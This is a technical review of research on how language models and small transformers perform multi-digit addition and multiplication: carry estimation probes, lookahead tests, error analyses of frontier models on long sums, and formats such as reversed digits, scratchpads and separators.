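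With this tolerance, the share of correct digits rose from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 28.1% to 32.4%. The procedure repaired 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged. Those two shares would give just under 89% correct digits, so the published figures don't quite agree. With no tolerance, the procedure repaired 44% of the wrong digits but spoiled 6% of the correct ones, and the share of fully correct answers fell to 23.2%.

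The procedure that Wen and colleagues describe as causal validation of the geometry overwrites the model's output with a digit computed outside the network, without changing any activation. It therefore shows what probes can decode, but not what the network uses. Correcting the output also doesn't require a carry. A single probe for the correct digit, used to replace the model's digit directly, reached 89.1% in Qwen3-4B. In the larger Qwen3-8B, this simpler method got 64.4% of complete answers right, compared with 57.1% for the procedure that uses a carry.

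The method was also no better at repairing carry errors than other errors. Of 705 mistakes, 657 were off by one, and the method repaired 96 of these (15%). It repaired 12 of the other 48 (25%), though with so few cases the difference could be chance.

To find the weak part, the researchers then supplied either the true carry or the true column sum and decoded only the other, with no tolerance.

| Column sum | Carry | All digits correct | Wrong digits repaired | Correct digits kept |
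|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | Decoded | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Decoded | True | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True | Decoded | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

The true carry helps more than the true column sum, and the researchers conclude that the noisy carry is the main cause of the model's failures.

With no tolerance, the final digit is always the column sum plus the carry, whatever the model wrote. Given the true carry, the digit is right exactly when the probe decodes the column sum correctly, so the 96.0% is the accuracy of the column-sum probe. The 90.5% is likewise the accuracy of the carry probe, which means the carry is harder to decode than the column sum.

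To judge whether it also causes the model's errors, we have to look at the digits the model got wrong. The column-sum probe was right on 69.3% of these and the carry probe on 65.4%, which is a small difference. The carry probe does worse overall mainly because it fails on 5.4% of the digits that the model wrote correctly, compared with 1.0% for the column-sum probe. The model evidently had the information it needed for those digits, so the fault lies with the probe. This may be partly because the researchers trained the probe to predict the potential as a continuous number and then rounded down. That method scored 92.1% at the fifth digit, while a probe trained directly on the three carry values scored 96.8%.

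The errors themselves are better evidence that the carry is to blame, because 93% of them are off by one. A mistake in adding up three digits could also be off by one, so the researchers trained another probe on equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs to recover the full column sum, from 0 to 27. The probe was right 89.4% of the time. This makes the carry the likelier source of most errors, but a fair number could still come from wrong column sums.

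### More operands and other models

The bathtub shape also appeared with four and five operands, but the fitted noise $\sigma$ rose from 0.05 with three operands to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. On random digits, the formula gives an average error rate of about $0.8\,\sigma$ per digit, or roughly 4%, 10% and 20% respectively. With five operands, the model would get the digit wrong about 5% of the time even in a column halfway between two thresholds.

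This describes the decline but doesn't explain it, because the researchers fitted $\sigma$ separately for each number of operands. The noise grows faster than it would if each operand added a small independent error. In that case, it would grow with the square root of the number of operands, and five operands would give 0.065, far less than 0.25. The researchers suggest that attention becomes diluted when it covers more digits, and they report that longer numbers also raise the noise, but they leave a full explanation to later work.

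They found similar paths and bathtubs in Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and in Gemma-3-4B on 10-digit numbers. From a noise level, we can also calculate the share of complete answers a model should get right if noisy carries were its only problem, assuming that errors in different columns are independent. The table compares this share with the published accuracy on three operands.

| Model | Digits per number | Fitted noise | Complete answers implied | Complete answers measured |
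|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.05 | about 65% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 0.07 | about 56% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 0.05 | about 60% | 56.3% |

For Qwen3-8B, the noise accounts for nearly all the failures. The two smaller models fail much more often than their fitted noise implies, even though Qwen3-4B has the same $\sigma$ as Qwen3-8B. The formula predicts a failure rate of at most 50%, even at a threshold, so Qwen3-4B must make many of its mistakes further from whole numbers than a noise of 0.05 would produce. The fitted $\sigma$ describes how narrow the peaks are but poorly predicts how often a model gets a sum wrong.

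The continuous paths may also be a sign of incomplete training. The researchers applied their analysis to the small addition-only transformers of Quirke and colleagues. A partly trained checkpoint showed continuous paths and a bathtub, while a fully trained one had separate regions with little in between. Separate regions would fit the view of Quirke and colleagues that their finished networks sort columns into the three cases 0, 1 and U instead of estimating a continuous quantity.

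### A test against one-column lookahead

The bathtub is consistent with the claim of Baeumel and colleagues that models use only the next column and guess when it leaves the carry open, because that rule also produces a bathtub. With three operands, the next column leaves the carry open when its sum ends in 8 or 9, which puts the potential within about 0.2 of a whole number.

The two accounts predict error peaks of different widths. For random digits, the one-column rule with a coin toss gives an error rate of about 45% at a potential of 0.95 and 28% at 0.90, while the noise model gives 16% and 2%. The narrow peaks in Qwen therefore favour the noise model. But a model that sometimes used one column and sometimes two would also have narrower peaks, and Wen and colleagues did not fit any alternative to their curve.

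A cleaner test holds the next column fixed and varies only the columns beyond it. The sums below test whether the model writes the correct hundreds digit. The noise model's error rates are for $\sigma = 0.05$.

| Sum | Tens sum | Units sum | Potential | Noise model | One-column rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 + 240 + 220 = 590 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 2% | 50% |
| 133 + 242 + 224 = 599 | 9 | 9 | 0.99 | 42% | 50% |
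| 139 + 249 + 228 = 616 | 9 | 26 | 1.16 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 140 + 240 + 220 = 600 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |

The most useful comparison is between 590 and 599, because the hundreds digits, the tens digits and the correct carry are the same in both sums. A transformer that ignores the units must therefore fail equally often on both, even if its guesses are biased. Under the noise model, the transformer should fail about 18 times as often on 599. The last row tests the opposite case, where the potential is exactly at the threshold but one column of lookahead is enough, because tens digits that sum to 10 always carry 1 here.

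Qwen would probably get sums this short right, because the noise level comes from ten-digit numbers. Testing this properly would require placing the same columns inside longer sums. The 10,000 answers already collected should contain enough cases. When the next column sums to 8 and the correct carry is 0, the potential can lie anywhere from 0.80 to just under 1.00. Random sums of this length should include a few hundred such columns with a potential close to 0.90 and a few hundred close to 0.99.

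The paper's sample error is slight evidence against the one-column rule. The digits in the next column add up to 7, and the largest possible carry-in, 2, would raise this only to 9. The rule therefore gives a definite carry of 0 and predicts no error, but the model wrongly wrote a 9. This single error could have another cause, such as a mistake in adding 7, 9 and 2.

The two-operand results of Baeumel and colleagues allow a rougher test. If the digits in their five sets are otherwise random, a noise level of 0.05 would give the following percentages of correct hundreds digits.

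| Example | Carry | Noise model | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | None | almost 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 236 + 125 | From the units, stops at the tens | 98 | 96 | 99 |
| 246 + 155 | From the units, through a tens column of 9 | 68 | 68 | 94 |
| 252 + 163 | From the tens | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| 256 + 142 | None, but the tens sum to 9 | 76 | 75 | 80 |

The match with Gemma-2 2B is partly luck, because the noise level comes from a different model and much longer sums. Still, this single value reproduces all five scores to within about two points, including the two whose total is higher than any one-column rule allows.

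Gemma-2 9B's results don't fit the noise model. Noise with a mean of zero would always make sums like 246 + 155 harder than sums like 256 + 142, because only the first kind includes potentials of exactly 1.00. Gemma-2 9B did much better on the first kind, 94% against 80%. The noise model could account for this if the estimate were also slightly too high on average, but that would add another parameter to fit.

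These scores don't show whether the model's estimate is noisy or whether it works out the carry exactly in some sums and guesses in the rest. Comparing sums that differ only in their units digits could distinguish the two. The potential is 1.01 in 246 + 155 and 1.07 in 249 + 158. With a noise level of 0.05, the error rate should fall from 42% on the first sum to 8% on the second. If the units digits don't affect whether the model calculates or guesses, it would do equally well on both.

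The same check would be worth making on stronger models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-rithmetic* that frontier models' carrying errors on sums of two numbers look largely like independent random failures. Errors that are independent from column to column could still become more frequent as the potential approaches a whole number, so grouping them by potential would show whether these models also estimate their carries.

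## Long sums in frontier models, and formats that give a model room to carry

Bie and colleagues found those carrying errors in sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. Their February 2026 paper, *AI-rithmetic*, covers six language models: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model for just the answer, which makes 10,000 sums per model. If a response contained several numbers, they counted it as correct when any of them was right.

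Accuracy fell well below 100% for all six models as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could execute code, because it usually ran a short Python script. It still made errors when it didn't run code or when it miscopied the result.

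Bie and colleagues varied the use of tools but not the amount of reasoning. Models such as GPT-5 can work through a problem before they answer, so some of these errors may come from hidden reasoning, where a model doesn't have to look ahead for carries. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Misaligned numbers and close carries

Most of the mistakes are of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. An answer counts as misaligned if its first six digits match such a shifted sum, for any shift of up to ten places. A random answer would match about one time in 50,000.

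For the other kind, Bie and colleagues look at the first wrong digit from the left. They call it a close carry error if the digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or if the digit is one too low and that column totals 10. The model has either carried on a total of 9 or failed to carry on a total of 10. A wrong digit picked at random would meet this definition only about 2% of the time.

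Misalignments and close carries together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. For the other three models, the share is between 55.6% and 77.5%. The paper gives separate shares for each kind only in charts, but it says that most of Claude's mistakes are close carries and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's are misalignments. If "most" means more than half, close carries make up less than 13% of GPT-5's mistakes and less than 43% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Across all the models, 8,081 responses had only a misalignment error, 9,347 had only a close carry error, and 543 fitted both definitions.

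The evidence links misalignment, which is unrelated to carrying, to how models split numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which tokenize digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which tokenize each digit separately, usually shifted by one. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, starting from the left, so a number whose length isn't a multiple of three ends in a shorter token. Its accuracy was clearly higher at lengths that are multiples of three. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so long tokens aren't harmful in themselves.

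### Which close carries need lookahead

Many close carry errors can't come from failing to look far enough ahead. A column whose digits sum to 10 always carries, whatever digits are to its right, so a model that misses this carry has made some other mistake.

Bie and colleagues don't separate these cases, because their column sums include the incoming carry. For example, they give the middle column of 199 + 199 a sum of 19, although its digits add to 18. A total of 10 can come from digits that sum to 10, or from digits that sum to 9 plus a carry. A total of 9 is just as ambiguous. The last column of the table shows how often each case occurs among close carries in long random numbers.

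| Sum | Tens digits sum to | Carry from the units | Total | Hundreds digit after a close carry error | Do the tens digits settle the carry? | Share of close carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 + 247 = 392 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 | Yes | 24% |
| 143 + 254 = 397 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 | No | 26% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 3 | No | 26% |
| 153 + 254 = 407 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | Yes | 24% |

A model that looks only one column ahead should fail in the middle two rows and never in the other two. The noise model predicts errors in all four rows, since each has a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1. Sorting the existing close carry errors by the sum of the digits alone would therefore be a good test of the one-column rule.

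The published results give some indication of how far the models look ahead. A column that sums to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one, which in long numbers happens half the time. A model that looks only one column ahead can therefore only guess when that column sums to 9, and would get about 38% of 20-digit sums and fewer than 1% of 100-digit sums right. With two columns of lookahead, it would get about 91% and 61% right. Any model that clearly exceeds 38% at 20 digits must be using more than the neighbouring column, whether in a single pass or through hidden working.

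Sums with long cascades were not the hardest for Olmo-3 either. All three versions of the model correctly answered at least 96.8% of Dalton's sums in which a carry travels through every column. They did worst, with 65.6% to 73.8% correct, on sums whose digits suggest carries but don't form a long chain. The models may have answered some of the long-cascade sums from memory, though, since Dalton's test included 9999 + 1.

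### Independent failures

Bie and colleagues also asked whether one carrying error makes another more likely. In their simplest model, every close carry fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. A sum with $n$ close carries then comes out right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

and the chance that exactly $i$ close carries succeed before the first failure is $p\,(1-p)^i$. If $p$ were 5%, for example, a model would get 46% of sums with 15 close carries right.

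They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They left out sums where the model made another kind of error, set $p$ to match each model's overall error rate, and compared the location of the first failure with the formula's prediction. The match was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models failed less often at the last close carry than predicted, in line with their higher accuracy on the final digits.

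So the risk of failing at a close carry depends little on how many columns remain to its right, and is roughly the same with about 70 columns left as with 20. This counts against the idea that the models try to work out the whole chain of carries at once and fail because it is too long. But it doesn't favour the one-column rule over the noise model, because under both, the risk depends mainly on the next few digits.

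If $p$ is the same for all close carries, about 47% of close carry errors should fall in the two rows of the table where lookahead isn't needed. The fit doesn't establish that $p$ is the same, because it only compares positions within the number, and the four kinds of close carry are spread evenly over those positions.

### Later models and longer reasoning

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, on Number Cookbook, a benchmark with 44 combinations of task and number format. Addition is only a small part of the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on shorter and longer inputs.

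| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | 85.0 |

Longer numbers were still harder for every model, but much less so for Gemini 3 with high thinking. This setting used 6,247 tokens per question, about 21 times the minimal setting's 293. It did worse than the minimal setting on shorter numbers, apparently because the additional reasoning introduced new mistakes. The minimal setting also does some working, since its visible responses averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 in the high setting.

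The gain on longer numbers shows that more steps help with calculation. We can't tell why from this gain alone, because written reasoning lets a model add from the right, store intermediate results and check its alignment. More specific changes to the format can separate some of these effects.

### Three ways a format can help

A new format can reduce the lookahead a digit requires, give the model more steps or positions at which to compute, or make it easier to find the digits that belong together. The formats tested so far differ in which of these they do. An improvement supports the lookahead account only if it comes from reduced lookahead.

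| Format | Lookahead needed | Room to compute | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer filled in from the units, with every digit in its usual place | None | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Answer written backwards | None | Unchanged | The answer now runs in the opposite direction to the operands |
| Running totals written backwards, with matching position labels | None | One extra sum per operand | Marked by the labels |
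| Spaces between the digits | Unchanged | One extra position per digit | Possibly easier |

### Starting with the units digit

A model that produces the units digit first needs no lookahead, because each digit it writes reveals the next carry. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so a 0 in the tens place of the answer shows that a carry came in from the units and that another goes into the hundreds.

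Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested the effect of digit order almost in isolation. They trained a small two-layer transformer on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers. It was a masked diffusion model, a type of language model that starts with every position of the answer hidden and can fill them in any order. They then ran the same trained network both from the units digit leftward and by the usual method, which always fills in the digit the network is most confident about.

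The table gives the percentage of complete answers that were correct. The sums in the lower rows contain a long run of columns that add up to 9. The table's last two columns are for PUMA, which trains the network on partial answers filled in by confidence.

| Columns in a row that sum to 9 | Standard training, by confidence | Standard training, units first | PUMA, by confidence | PUMA, units first |
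|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| At least 12 | 99.6 | 100 | 86.4 | 100 |
| At least 20 | 98.4 | 100 | 82.6 | 100 |
| At least 28 | 99.2 | 100 | 90.8 | 100 |

Both orders use the same weights, digit places and number of steps, so only the information available at each step can explain the difference. This is good evidence that a lack of lookahead causes errors in these networks.

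The errors fit this explanation. On the long runs they examined, Kim and No found that every error by confidence fell on the first column to the left of the run, and that the network used that column's digits to predict the incoming carry. In one example, the digits 5 and 1 received a carry and should have given 7, but the network wrote 6. Because 5 and 1 sum to only 6, the column doesn't produce a carry, and the network treated it as if it didn't receive one either.

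With PUMA, the network filled in this digit before any digit of the run in 751 cases (32.9%). It followed the same guess in all of them, and the guess was right in 441 and wrong in 310, so the network apparently had no information about the carry from the columns to the right in these cases.

With standard training, the network jumped ahead like this in only 0.2% of cases. It usually filled in at least part of the run first, so its high accuracy when filling in digits in order of confidence doesn't show that it can look 28 columns ahead. The right order also doesn't help a network that hasn't learned the single steps. A network trained with another method, PAPL, solved 99.9% of ordinary sums but only about 3% of those with the longest runs, in either order.

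The effect also appeared in LLaDA-8B, a pretrained diffusion model. On 200 sums with a run of 28 columns, the model failed on 8.5% when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, and on none when it started with the units. However, runs this long almost never occur by chance, and ordinary language models use neither order, since they write from left to right.

Olmo-3 does write from left to right, but asking it for the digits in reverse made things worse. In Dalton's test, the DPO version fell from 78.7% to 43.8%, and the two versions described earlier also did worse. Reversing the answer changes the distance between each digit and its operand digits as well as the lookahead. This distance stays about the same throughout a normal answer but grows with every step in a reversed one. A model that has rarely seen the format may lose more from the growing distance than it gains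 from knowing the carries. In a survey of the field, Ni similarly reports that formats that greatly help models trained on them from the start often fail to help models that have already been trained.

### Running totals for many operands

With many operands, a model also has to add up a tall column. A scratchpad, which is working that the model writes before the answer, can break this into smaller steps. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write a running total after each operand. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201. The model pads them with leading zeros and writes them backwards, as 000, 750, 501 and 102.

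Each step now adds only two numbers, so no carry can exceed 1. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the running totals are 186, 447, 645 and 901. The model never has to add four digits in a column at once or carry a 3 from the tens.

The other part of the method is position coupling, which helps the model find the right digits. Transformers usually receive a label for each token's place in the text. Position coupling instead labels digits by place value, so all units digits share one label and all tens digits share another. A second set of labels links each operand to its running total.

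Cho and colleagues trained models on sums of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, then tested them on up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits. Without the scratchpad, the models solved sums within the training range but almost none beyond it, even with position coupling. With the scratchpad but other ways of marking position, they barely solved sums of 13 numbers with 12 digits each. With both, the main model's median accuracy over several training runs was at least 67.8% for every combination of number count and digit length, and a smaller two-layer model's was at least 90%. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy on them means getting about 99.99% of individual tokens right.

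These gains don't support the lookahead account. In the paper's worked comparison, the version without a scratchpad also writes its answer starting from the units digit, so it doesn't need lookahead either. Such models still failed on larger problems. The improvement must come from the extra steps and the better alignment, and the models evidently needed both, since neither was enough alone.

The extra steps change what the model attends to. When adding eleven numbers, a model without the scratchpad attended to one digit from every operand at once. With the scratchpad and coupling, each attention head mostly focused on one digit of the current operand and one of the last running total. Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer with four heads can carry out the whole procedure, although this doesn't show that training will produce such a model.

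Within the training range, the models without a scratchpad could add ten numbers directly, which Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B could not, so a transformer trained on tall columns can add them. Training models on running totals written in the normal direction could isolate the role of lookahead, because the columns would stay short but the model would again have to anticipate every carry.

### Spaces between digits, and a ring of carries

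Separators are extra tokens placed between the digits, which stay in their normal order. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, published in October 2026, uses them in multiplication, where carries are much larger than in addition. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of two four-digit numbers, such as 0123 × 0456 = 00056088. With a space between the digits, three training runs got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers completely right. The one run without spaces got 1%.

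The difference comes mainly from the middle digits of the answer, which depend on the most pairs of digits and receive large carries. With spaces, the network learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, but without spaces it never learned the middle digits, even in a run twice as long.

Spaces change where the network computes each digit. They don't shorten the lookahead, because the network still writes the leading digit first. A transformer predicts a token from the position before it. Without spaces, that position holds the previous digit, so the same vector has to represent one digit and prepare the next. A space between the digits gives the network a separate position for preparing the next one. The researchers consider this a plausible reason for the improvement, but they haven't tested it against the alternatives that the extra positions simply allow more computation or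 that the spaces make the columns easier to line up.

The researchers took the network's activations at the blank position before the digit in column 3 and reduced them to two dimensions. After the fourth layer, the points lay on a ring in order of their carry-in, which can range from 0 to 30 in these problems. After the last layer, this order had disappeared, and the points were grouped by the digit the network was about to write.

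To find out whether the network uses this state, the researchers swapped it between problems with different carries. Suppose the products in column 3 add up to 83 and the carry is 10, so the total is 93 and the digit is 3. With a carry of 5, the total would be 88 and the digit 8. Replacing the activations at this one position with those from a problem with a carry of 5 produced the predicted digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. At other positions, the same swap had almost no effect from the third layer onwards.

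Another test, with carry differences of several sizes, used a swap at the same position and depth as the one that reached 84%. This time, the digit in column 3 shifted by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases. The results may differ because this test measured the shift from the digit before the swap and averaged over two trained networks.

Both tests use the matched pairs described earlier, which can't separate the carry from the column's finished total. The ring is better evidence for the carry at the fourth layer, because its points there vary with the carry, not the digit. But this pattern doesn't show whether a swap transfers the carry or the total.

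Other columns get their carries differently. For column 4, swapping the column's own blank position had no effect up to the fourth layer. Swapping the blank before the next digit to the left produced the predicted digit in 36% to 39% of cases after the third and fourth layers. That digit comes earlier in the answer and also depends on the carry into column 4, so the network seems to work out the carry there and pass it on. A search limited to the position just before column 4's digit would have missed most of this computation.

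Nearly all of the network's remaining errors are off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this, but so would a small error in the digit itself, because the network also arranges the digits 0 to 9 in a circle, where neighbours are easy to confuse.

Pretrained models can fail at multiplication in a different way. *Close enough?* (2026), another October study, examined errors by small Qwen3.5 models. When the 2-billion-parameter model got the tens digit wrong, its digit differed from the correct one by an even number in 92.7% of 3,542 cases, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. A carry that is off by one shifts the digit by an odd amount, so it can explain at most 7.3% of these errors. The ring of carries may therefore be specific to networks trained on this task and format.

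The evidence on whether separators help with addition is mixed. Bie and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse in which GPT-4 added more accurately when separators grouped the digits from the right. The improvement probably comes from alignment, since these groups line up with place value. When Dalton put a vertical bar between the operands' digits, the accuracy of Olmo-3's Full version fell from 85.9% to 56.3%, and the other two versions also did worse. But the two conditions used different sums, and Olmo-3 had probably seen few numbers written this way. The bars appeared only in the question, so the model had no blank positions in the answer where it could prepare a carry.
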